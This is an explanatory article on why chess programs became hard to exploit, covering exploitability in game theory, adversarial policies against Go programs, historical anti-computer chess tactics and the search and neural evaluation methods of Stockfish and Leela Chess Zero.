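# Chess engines and solved games: how some game programs became hard to exploit

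## What does it mean for a game program to be exploitable?

A game program is exploitable if some opponent can score more against it than perfect play by both sides would give. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that Go programs far stronger than any human lose reliably to trick strategies, one of them simple enough to teach to a person. Chess engines once had similar weaknesses but no longer seem to, although some engines work in much the same way as the Go programs.

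### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. Chess fits this description if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A strategy specifies a move, or the probabilities of choosing among several, for every situation that can arise. Each player has a minimax value, which is the most that player can guarantee on average whatever the opponent does. A strategy that guarantees this value is optimal. Two optimal strategies played against each other form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching to another strategy.

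Now fix one player's strategy, $\sigma$, and let the opponent study it. The opponent's best response is whichever strategy scores highest against $\sigma$ in particular. Exploitability is the amount by which that score exceeds the opponent's minimax value, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma) - v$$

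Here $u(\tau, \sigma)$ is the opponent's average payoff from playing $\tau$ against $\sigma$, and $v$ is the opponent's minimax value. The result is never negative, and zero means that $\sigma$ is optimal. Some papers, including *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), average the gain over both seats, while others report the sum, so published figures can differ by a factor of two.

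In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the game's value is zero, because a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody. Another player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, which averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock would break even, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is a best response and this player's exploitability is 0.25.

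Always playing paper is a terrible strategy, because anyone who notices can play scissors and win every game. Its exploitability is 1, four times that of the rock-favoring player it beats. *StratFormer* (2026) explains more generally that a best response can become highly exploitable if it relies on a wrong model of the opponent. A player who picks each option a third of the time never loses on average, but also gains nothing on average against the player who favors rock.

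This is why results against a few fixed opponents are a poor guide to exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train a network to play Leduc, a simplified poker game with a six-card deck. The network lost 0.72 chips a game to a nearly optimal opponent, but a best response would have won about 2.4 chips a game from it, slightly more than from a player who acts at random.

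Poker and rock-paper-scissors are games of imperfect information. Players act without seeing something relevant, such as the other's cards or the choice the other is about to reveal, so it helps to be unpredictable. Chess, checkers and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position and an optimal strategy need not involve chance. (Backgammon hides nothing either, though the dice add luck.) When information is imperfect, an equilibrium strategy secures an average result over many games but can still lose individual ones. In Fog of War chess, for example, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, and the program Obscuro aims for equilibrium play and therefore randomises its moves. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), it will occasionally lose in two moves as Black, so a beginner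 who tries the right opening has some chance of beating it.

### The price of a losing line

The formula has a more basic defect for chess. If an engine runs with fixed settings, so that it always plays the same move in the same position, its opponent alone decides how the game goes. Nobody has proved the result of chess under perfect play, but if it is a draw, as most experts believe, the engine's exploitability is 1 if any sequence of moves checkmates it and 0 if none does. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong program that loses to one clever line therefore gets the same score as a program that always resigns.

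It is more useful to ask how hard it is to find a line of play that beats the program. Engines that run on several processor cores do not repeat their moves exactly, so an attacker needs a plan that still works when the replies change slightly, which is harder to find than a fixed list of moves to memorise. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of robustness that also apply to other games. A program is human-robust if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. It has high training-compute robustness if training an opponent to beat it takes a great deal of computation. It has inference-compute robustness if it can overcome a weakness when given more time to compute its moves.

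Timbers and colleagues tried to measure exploitability in chess. They built their own copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, and then trained a second program to beat it. The attack worked against an early version of the copy, saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed against versions from 100,000 steps onwards. This is limited evidence that programs become harder to exploit as they get better, because the copy was fairly weak. It could beat Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, only up to level 5 of its adjustable strength. The researchers also suspect that the attack failed because the attacker never won a first game and so had nothing to learn from. How strongly a failed attack suggests that a program is hard to exploit depends on how good the attack was.

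People often use the word "robust" for three different properties. A program that never loses does at least as well as the minimax value against every opponent. A program that is hard to beat may have any number of losing lines, as long as nobody can find one with reasonable effort. A program that judges every position correctly knows whether any legal position is a win, draw or loss, including positions it would never enter. Judging every position correctly guarantees that a program never loses, if it acts on those judgements, and a program that never loses is also hard to beat, but neither implication holds in reverse.

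Solved games show how often a strong program can still make mistakes, because an exact solver can check every move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program that learned to play Connect Four strongly but agreed with the solver on only 78.5% of moves. It made at least one error in each of its 60 test games against itself. On positions reached by random moves, agreement fell to 59%. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because the solver's score also rewards winning quickly, but in a sample game the program's position swung between won, drawn and lost.

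Kong and colleagues also studied Chomp, in which players take turns biting a square out of a grid together with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. They used the solver's answers in training, and on a 10-by-11 board the program then played 60 games against itself without a mistake. On random positions from the same board, it found a correct move in only 29 of 35 cases. A program can therefore play perfectly from the starting position and still make mistakes in other positions, which a clever opponent might steer towards.

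### Cycles as the sign of an exploit

A program that beats another may simply be the better player, so to tell an exploit from superior play, researchers look for a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) calls a game fully transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, each more than half the time, A also beats C more than half the time. Non-transitivity is the failure of this rule, and a cycle is its pure form.

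*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop of wins as its test of exploitability. Its adversarial policy, a program trained only to beat one target, won more than 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program of the time. KataGo beats human professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary, so skill at Go cannot explain the adversary's wins. The paper also tracks computation, because otherwise a copy of KataGo trained for longer than its victim could be called an adversary. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

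Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that such loops should be rare near the top of a game. They propose that strategies of middling skill form enormous loops, which become rarer as play approaches the optimum, and they prove that Go contains a loop at least $2^{1000}$ strategies long. Human chess seems to fit this pattern. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) drew on over a billion online game records and found that loops were most common around the ratings most players have, roughly 1300 to 1700, and less common at higher ratings.

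The human records are less reassuring about chess engines than they seem, because they describe people who were playing to beat the whole field. Few humans ever devote themselves to a strategy that works only against a single opponent, as an adversarial policy does. KataGo, a Go program, was near the top by any ordinary measure, but a player with little general skill still beat it.

### How programs choose moves

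Where a program can go wrong depends on how it picks its moves. Almost all programs contain an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. Early evaluation functions added up material and a few handwritten rules, while modern ones are mostly neural networks. Both kinds produce estimates, so an opponent who can steer the game towards positions with bad estimates has a way to exploit the program.

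Alpha-beta search, the look-ahead that Stockfish uses, tries moves and replies to some depth, scores the final positions with an evaluation function, and works back on the assumption that each side picks its best option. It saves effort by skipping moves that cannot change the result. If White already has a move that holds the draw, and the search finds that a second move allows a winning reply, Black's other replies to the second move no longer matter, because White will not play it. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking six half-moves ahead leads to 729 million final positions, but alpha-beta needs to score only about 54,000 of them if it always tries the best move first. Plain alpha-beta skips only moves that cannot affect the result, so its errors come from the evaluation function or from stopping too soon.

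KataGo and the chess engine Leela Chess Zero both use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree one position at a time. From the current position, the search walks down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the neural network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it takes the network's estimate of the result and updates the averages along the path. Each walk is called a visit. After a set number of visits, the program usually plays the most visited move. A strong move may get very few visits if the network rates it as hopeless.

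In self-play, a program trains on games against itself. Under the AlphaZero recipe, the network learns to imitate the moves selected by the search and to predict who won, and the improved network then guides the next round of search. There is reason to expect this to produce robust players, since Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium and that training tends to uncover and remove easy exploits. But real self-play is not guaranteed to converge in a game with cycles. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that playing an opponent with identical habits leaves whole kinds of position unexplored.

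Exhaustive solution works backwards from finished games and uses no estimates. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent, and otherwise drawn. A game is weakly solved once someone has proved the result from the starting position and given a strategy that secures it. Positions that the strategy avoids may remain unsolved. Chess as a whole is far too big to solve exhaustively, but endings with few pieces can be solved this way.

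### What a rating measures

Strength in chess comes as an Elo rating, a number whose differences predict scores. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{-2})$, or about 99%, which could mean 98 wins and 2 draws in a hundred games. TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. The gaps between engines are smaller. The Stockfish project reports that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, and a 44-point lead gives an expected score of about 56%.

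The comparison with Carlsen is loose, because a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players who produced it. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), a bulletin from volunteer engine testers, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, where the variant of chess and the set of opponents are different.

Elo ratings cannot represent exploits like this because they give each player a single number, which cannot describe a cycle where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A program that scores 97% against KataGo should be rated about 600 points above it, but if that program also loses to amateurs, it should be rated below them. No single rating can meet both conditions. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when results are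 not transitive, the ratings can depend on who plays whom and how often. If the adversary never enters the rating pool, its wins do not affect KataGo's rating.

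## How did people beat chess programs, and when did that stop working?

For decades, strong players beat the best chess programs by steering towards positions where threats took more moves to develop than the program could calculate. The last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005. Grandmasters still got results in very fast games for some years after that. Amateurs still report wins over Stockfish, but the conditions of those games matter a great deal.

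### The horizon effect

Suppose a program looks exactly three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player) and scores the positions it reaches, without examining the fourth half-move. To avoid stopping in the middle of a series of captures, most early programs then searched captures only, until none were left. This extension is called quiescence search. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name "horizon effect" to the errors that arise when a program's scoring of positions interacts badly with its rule for stopping the search.

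Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, goes through an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. A black pawn attacks a white bishop. If the bishop retreats, Black can trap it by pushing another pawn, so White is going to lose it. A program that searches three half-moves goes wrong as follows:

1. It tries the retreat. Black pushes the pawn and the bishop takes it, which uses up the three half-moves. The captures-only extension then finds that Black recaptures, so the program correctly scores this line as losing a bishop for a pawn.
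2. It tries advancing a central pawn first. Black takes that pawn and the bishop retreats, which again makes three half-moves. Black now has no capture that wins anything. The pawn push that traps the bishop is not a capture, so the extension never considers it, and the program scores this line as losing only a pawn.
3. It therefore gives up the pawn. The bishop is still doomed, and on the next turn the same arithmetic favours swapping a rook for a less valuable piece, which delays the loss again.

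Friedel used this against a commercial chess computer in 1983. The computer had winning pawns and a knight stuck in the corner, where Friedel's king could take it at once. Taking it would have lost the game, because the computer's king would have had time to help the pawns advance. Friedel moved his king away instead. The computer's search now showed the king coming back for the knight, so it gave up two pawns, one after the other, to delay this, and the game was a draw. Such tricks do not work on later programs. In a related position, where programs of the time gave up a win trying to save a doomed rook, Friedel gave a modern engine running in a web browser a thousandth of a second per move, and it still won easily.

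### Anti-computer play

Faster machines searched further ahead, so people needed plans that took longer to work. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses that grandmasters found when they began to study programs' games seriously, around 1990. Programs played badly in closed positions, where interlocked pawns block the board and pieces must manoeuvre for a long time before anything happens. They rarely gave any other advantage more weight than a pawn, so a player could offer one in return for a lasting attack. They overvalued pieces that were permanently trapped. In quiet positions they often made aggressive moves that weakened their own side. David Levy, a Scottish master who beat a series of programs, described his method as "do nothing but do it very well". Players also made odd early moves to get the program out of its opening book, the stored library of moves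 that it could play without calculation.

In 1991, the Australian master Darryl Johansen beat Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue. Johansen closed the centre on move 7. That left Deep Thought, playing Black, with only one active plan, advancing the pawn in front of the king's bishop, and it never did so. Müller and Schaeffer criticise almost all its moves from 15 to 22, which were little more than waiting moves while Johansen prepared an attack on the other side of the board. White did not win a pawn until move 28, and Black resigned on move 37. For most of that time, the losses were too many moves ahead for the search to find, and the evaluation function had no term that would have led Deep Thought to start its own attack.

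Against programs, the former world championship challenger David Bronstein complicated the position, gave up a pawn, which he thought would make the program overrate its position, and then attacked the king. At the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where people played only against computers, he scored 11½ points out of 12 in 1992 and 1993.

These methods did not always work. In 1990 Bronstein lost to the program Hitech in 24 moves, after an opening that may have been meant to take it outside its stored opening moves. In 1995 Zsuzsa Polgar, who soon became women's world champion, simplified to an endgame against MChess Pro, as the standard advice recommended, and lost. Programs also improved faster than people did. In the Harvard Cup, a series of 25-minute games between grandmasters and programs, the humans took 84% of the points in 1989 and 65% in 1995. At the Aegon tournament, the computers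 outscored the humans for the first time in 1993, by 98½ to 93½.

Programmers could repair a weakness once someone exposed it. In 1993 the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen beat a prototype of Deep Blue by exchanging its knights and leaving it with two bishops that had no open lines. The team found that the program failed to open diagonals for its bishops and that they had restricted its search too much. After they adjusted it, Larsen drew the other three games. IBM later hired Joel Benjamin, who had the best record of any grandmaster in the Harvard Cup, to find Deep Blue's weaknesses before Kasparov did.

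### From Deep Blue to Deep Fritz

These are the main matches played at normal tournament speed without handicaps:

| Date | Human | Program | Score (human first) | Positions searched per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 | about 100 million |
| May 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ | about 200 million |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 3.5 million |
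| Early 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 | 3 million |
| June 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ | 200 million |
| Nov.–Dec. 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 8 million |

Kasparov, then world champion, lost the first game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue by allowing an open, tactical fight, which The Independent's *chess* column said everyone knew to avoid against a computer. He then studied the program's play, won three of the other five games and drew two. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected him to win the rematch comfortably.

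Kasparov won the first game of the rematch with textbook anti-computer play. He gave up a rook for a less valuable piece and a pawn, and none of his pieces crossed the middle of the board. In the second game he chose a closed opening, and Deep Blue beat him in the kind of position that computers were supposed to play badly. At one point it was about to make a queen move that won material, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return. After 15 minutes, five times its normal allowance, it chose a quiet bishop move that kept its gains and denied him that play. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suggested a person had intervened. But he resigned in a position where he could have forced a draw by endless checks. He missed the draw, and so did Deep Blue, whose search still stopped a few half-moves short of it.

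Three draws followed, and then Kasparov lost the last game in 19 moves after a well-known opening mistake. Schaeffer and Plaat think he simply played two moves in the wrong order. According to *Deep Blue Kasparov, 1997, Game 6*, Deep Blue's designer Feng-hsiung Hsu suspects he chose the move deliberately as an anti-computer tactic. Kasparov said afterwards that his strategy had worked perfectly in the first game and never again. Schaeffer and Plaat nevertheless thought he had played the better chess and failed to take his chances, and six games are too few to settle the matter.

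Kramnik, who took Kasparov's title in 2000, had better conditions for finding an exploit. Before his 2002 match against Deep Fritz, the program's makers froze it and gave him a copy to practise against for months. He won the second and third games by exchanging queens early and slowly outplaying the program. In the fifth he blundered a piece, and in the sixth he sacrificed one for an attack that failed. ChessBase (2002), the news site of the company that makes Fritz, reported that he reached a typical anti-computer position again in game seven but had to defend for a draw. He could still find positions that suited him, but he had to play them almost without error.

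Adams, ranked seventh in the world, got one draw in six games against Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware. He had not spent months preparing, as Kramnik had. In November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov, a former world champion, won a game against Fritz at an event in Bilbao, though the computers won the event 8–4. A year later Kramnik lost to a new version of Deep Fritz (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). He aimed for slow, positional games in the first five rounds and drew four, but lost the other when he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last round, he played more sharply and lost.

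No major match without a handicap has followed. The grandmaster Vadim Milov played two games without a handicap against the program Rybka in 2008, with the advantage of the white pieces in both, and ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* reports a loss and a draw. In a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik writes that humans no longer had any chance from around 2010. Later grandmasters took this for granted. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, written when Stockfish 5 was current, a grandmaster thought that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a match of four or five games. The matches stopped because nobody doubted the result any more, so there has been little serious testing of anti-computer play since.

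### Locked boards and fast clocks

Anti-computer play survived longest in fast games, where the program had little time and a person could block the position and wait. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, in a game with three minutes per player and no extra time per move. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura let Rybka advance until the pawns blocked the whole board, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka scored its position highly because of the extra material, but it had no way through the pawns.

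Chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka's search applied this rule and scored such a draw as zero. As the limit approached, the draw came within range of the search. A pawn move would restart the count, and the search rated any pawn move above the draw if the resulting score was above zero. Rybka therefore broke open its own blockade with a bad pawn move. Short of time, it then missed a chance to set up a defence that would have held, and Nakamura won in 271 moves, promoting most of his pawns to bishops along the way. This was the horizon effect again, since Rybka damaged its position to push the draw beyond the range of its search.

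*What a way to win* describes a game between Rybka and another engine, Zappa, in which Zappa's operator took advantage of this habit. Zappa had no winning chances, but the operator declined a draw, knowing that Rybka would soon sacrifice a pawn to avoid the 50-move rule.

More thinking time would not necessarily have helped the programs. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, gave Fritz 9 an almost completely blocked position from an earlier game against Fritz 7 that was drawn after 192 moves. After 15 minutes, Fritz 9 still evaluated White as 2.6 pawns ahead. Mackenzie later found some ways White could try to open the position, but thought Black could probably meet them.

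Andrew Tang's match against Leela Chess Zero in 2018 exposed a different weakness. Leela was still new, and the version that Tang faced ran on a single mid-range graphics card. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*, Tang, a grandmaster known for very fast play, scored 4 points out of 44:

- He lost all six of the slower games, which gave each player 5 or 15 minutes plus two seconds a move.
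- He drew three of the eight one-minute games, all by setting up a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break into, and waiting for the 50-move rule.
- He won one and drew three of the last 30 games, most of which gave each player 15 seconds in total.

In the game Tang won, Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a pawn capture that lost its queen to a simple two-move trick. Its network gave the capture a 90% probability of being the right move and Tang's winning reply only 10%, and the search hardly checked either figure in that time. The organisers estimate that Leela would have avoided the mistake with a quarter of a second. An alpha-beta program that searched even a few half-moves would have found the trick, so the old advice to avoid tactics against computers did not apply to a neural network with almost no time to search.

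### Depth, evaluation and speed

Three things improved together, and the match results only partly separate their effects. In the early 1980s speed seems to have mattered most. Kathy and Dan Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, attributed 90% of the progress to faster calculation and 10% to better evaluation. Between Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov, its speed doubled, and IBM's *Deep Blue* also mentions a more powerful evaluation function, better endgame databases and more grandmaster advisers. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the biggest gains were in the evaluation function, where the team had worked on positions that computers were known to play badly.

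After 1997, better software made up for a lack of speed. Fritz searched 3.5 million moves a second, less than 2% of Deep Blue's speed, according to a magazine report on the match in Bahrain (Arthur, 2002). Yet Kramnik concluded that Fritz was the better player after using it on a laptop to go through Deep Blue's 1997 games. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when deep calculation was needed, and usually a slightly better one when the choice depended on positional judgement. This is one player's opinion, but results also suggest that software could make up for speed. In 2009 a chess program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

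It is harder to say how much of the improvement in software came from deeper search and how much from better evaluation. Programmers learned to make programs search promising lines further and cut others short, so a slower program could look further ahead while examining fewer positions. Müller and Schaeffer describe this work on the commercial programs of the 1990s, but consider the chess knowledge that programmers added more important. Extra search also helped more with short-term blunders than with mistakes in closed positions. Leela needed only a fraction of a second more to detect the loss of its queen, whereas 15 minutes of search did not improve Fritz's evaluation of a blocked position. Faster computers alone would therefore have removed the blunders long before the mistakes in closed positions.

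### Claims against today's Stockfish

Players still post wins and draws against Stockfish, usually by locking the pawns. In *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position*, top_igrok_best reports beating level 8, the strongest setting for games against the computer on the chess site Lichess. The player chose a solid opening, exchanged pieces, closed the position, and won when the engine resigned.

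However, the engine resigned only because the game had reached move 151. According to the same post, Stockfish on Lichess does this at every level, even when it has a much better position. After move 37 the engine's score favoured its own side by 2.1 pawns, in a position that the player considers an obvious draw. So the game shows at most that a person can hold a locked position for 151 moves. The post does not give the engine's version, hardware or thinking time. The game seems to have had no clock, because the player promises to try again with one, and a postscript says that this succeeded too. Much like Rybka in 2008, Stockfish let the player take a pawn for free rather than allow a draw by the 50-move rule.

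Other players claim only draws. *My first draw against SF level 8!* describes a draw after weeks of playing nothing but level 8. The player found that the engine played better with long time limits, which let it think longer, and on a computer rather than a phone. The strength of level 8 therefore varies, and a result against it means little unless the time limit and device are known. *Against Stockfish* reports a draw in slow correspondence play after more than ten failed attempts.

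To show convincingly that they can exploit a chess engine, a person would need to name the version and hardware, give the engine minutes rather than seconds for each move, and play on to checkmate or a draw under the rules of chess. The result would also have to be repeatable, as the tricks against KataGo are. Stockfish is free, so anyone can practise against a private copy as long as they like, which Kasparov could not do with Deep Blue. Nobody is known to have found a way to beat Stockfish at full strength, and locked positions seem to offer a person an occasional draw at most.

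## Does the strength of chess engines come from search or from learned evaluation?

Chess engines get their strength from both search and learned evaluation. Leela loses between 440 and 570 rating points without search, and a better network has added about 100 points to each of the two leading engines. The two also overlap, because both engines' networks learn from the results of earlier searches, and Leela's network has learned to look a few moves ahead on its own. Almost all of these results measure average strength, and few involve an opponent trying to exploit a particular engine.

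### How Stockfish searches

Alpha-beta search saves the most work when it tries the best move first. Stockfish gets close to this order through iterative deepening. It searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out, and starts each round with the best move from the round before. It also stores positions it has already examined in a large transposition table, in case a different order of moves leads to the same position. The Chessprogramming wiki also lists principal variation search among Stockfish's methods. In this search, the engine works out an exact score for the first move and only tests whether each later move is better. A move that passes this test gets a full search.

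These methods reduce the work and barely change the answer. Stockfish also uses shortcuts that rely on guesses. In null-move pruning, the engine lets the side to move pass, which is illegal in chess, and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If that side is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the engine drops the branch on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. This assumption fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing because every legal move worsens their position. Zugzwang is common when few pieces are left, so engines restrict the method in such endings.

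With late move reductions, the engine searches moves far down the list less deeply because they are rarely best. It might search them eight half-moves ahead and the first move twelve. If one of them scores better than expected, the engine searches it again at greater depth. But a quiet move whose point appears only on the eleventh half-move may score badly in the shallower search and never be searched more deeply.

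Stockfish still ends each line with a quiescence search of the captures. Pruning and reductions let it search much deeper than plain alpha-beta could in the same time, but they add a new kind of error, since the engine can skip the reply that refutes its move. More time usually fixes this, because each round of iterative deepening also extends the reduced searches.

### Stockfish's evaluation network

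Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions using expert-written rules for factors such as material, pawn structure and king safety. In August of that year, its developers added NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" first used in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on millions of positions that had been evaluated by moderate-depth searches. The network therefore learned to estimate the result of such a search without running it.

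Each input to the 2020 network is a yes-or-no fact that combines the square of a king with the square of one other piece, such as "king on g1, own knight on f3". There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece, which gives about 41,000 possible inputs for each king. At most 30 of these are true at once. The first layer turns the true inputs into 256 numbers for each king. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) counts 10.5 million parameters in this layer and only 17,500 in the three small layers that follow.

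Recomputing the first layer for every position would be slow, but a move changes very little of it. For one king, the layer's output before any further processing is

$$a = b + \sum_{i \in A} w_i$$

where $A$ is the set of true inputs, $w_i$ is the list of 256 weights belonging to input $i$, and $b$ is a constant list. If a knight goes from f3 to e5, one input becomes false and another becomes true, so the engine can write

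$$a' = a - w_{\text{knight on f3}} + w_{\text{knight on e5}}$$

This replaces a sum of up to 30 lists with one subtraction and one addition. A capture needs one more subtraction, for the captured piece. The blog Chess for All Ages (2020) points out that the shortcut fails when a king moves, because every input that includes that king's square changes and the engine has to add up that king's half again. The later layers change completely with every move, but they are small enough to compute from scratch.

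### Search speed against evaluation

The network was still slower than the old rules. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports a speed of more than 50 million positions a second, half of Stockfish's previous speed. But the network made Stockfish much stronger. In 60,000 very fast games, with ten seconds per player and a tenth of a second added per move, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version without it, a lead of 93 Elo. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89.

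So the better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. Estimating how much it added by itself requires knowing how speed affects Elo. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a copy of notes from Stockfish's testing project, estimates that a 1% increase in speed adds 2.1 Elo in games of ten seconds per player and 1.43 Elo in games of a minute. The estimate is meant for increases below about 5%. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the speed would add about 145 Elo in the shorter games and about 100 in the longer ones. Halving the speed would then have lowered Stockfish's rating by about 145 Elo in the fast test, and the network's better evaluation must have added around 240 to leave it 93 ahead. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the new evaluation added more Elo than doubling the speed would have.

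The gain from extra search shrinks as the engine gets more time. In the forum thread *Stockfish 8*, Kai Laskos puts the gain from doubling thinking time at about 90 Elo in games of a few minutes, for a version that still used handwritten rules. In the 2021 thread *Calculate Elo increased based on having 8, 16 or 32 cores*, Larry Kaufman, one of the programmers of the engine Komodo, expected smaller gains after NNUE because an engine already played so much better on a single thread that more threads had less to add.

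Stockfish moved from handwritten rules to a neural network gradually. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a hybrid from August 2020 that used the network when material was fairly even and the faster handwritten function otherwise, which gained another 20 Elo. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor. Training also improved, and the Stockfish team credits the more accurate evaluation in version 14 partly to a collaboration with the Leela project. In August 2023 the developers deleted the handwritten function, which was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*.

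### How Leela chooses what to examine

Leela's network is far larger and slower than Stockfish's, so it has to be much more selective. It has two main outputs. The policy gives every legal move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. At each position on its way down the tree, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

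Programmers call this rule PUCT. $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of visits that went through the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of those visits that continued with the move. $c$ sets how much the search explores. In Leela, it starts at 1.745 by default and rises slowly with the number of visits, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025).

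Suppose the policy gives a natural move 70% and a sacrifice 1%. The natural move has averaged 0.2. Leela assumes that an untried move is somewhat worse than the position as a whole, so let the sacrifice start at −0.1. After 100 visits, 90 of them to the natural move, the totals are:

- natural move: 0.2 + 1.745 × 0.7 × 10/91 ≈ 0.33
- sacrifice: −0.1 + 1.745 × 0.01 × 10/1 ≈ 0.07

The sacrifice gets its first visit only after a little over 400 visits. If the value output then rates the resulting position as winning, the move's average value jumps and the next visits go there. If the value output wrongly rates the position at −0.8, the second visit comes several thousand visits later. PUCT never rules out a move permanently, but a low policy figure followed by a bad value estimate can effectively rule one out within the time of a real game.

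The visits also serve as training data, since the policy learns to predict what share of them each move received in Leela's self-play games.

Leela's early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. Each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop in one corner with its target in the opposite corner. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, argue that this suits Go better than chess, where pieces often act over long distances. In a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, every square can draw on every other square in a single layer. Components called attention heads determine which squares each square draws on. Monroe and Chalmers found that most of the heads in their largest network followed the moves of a particular piece. For example, one head linked each square to those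 a knight's move away, and another did the same for a rook.

### Playing without search

The most direct way to find out what search contributes is to remove it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this for Leela and for AlphaZero and ran a tournament with both versions of each:

| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With search (400 simulations a move) |
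|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |

"Policy alone" means playing the move the policy rates highest. "Value alone" means trying each legal move and choosing the one that leads to the position with the best value, which is already a search one half-move deep. Search added more to AlphaZero, whose network was weaker. Engine tournaments typically use many more than 400 simulations, so the full contribution of search must be larger.

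The same tournament included two versions of Stockfish 16 that used about the same total time per position. One searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds and reached an Elo of 2711. The other ran a single search of the position for 1.5 seconds and reached 2935. The single search gained more than 200 Elo because it could drop bad moves quickly and spend the time on the others.

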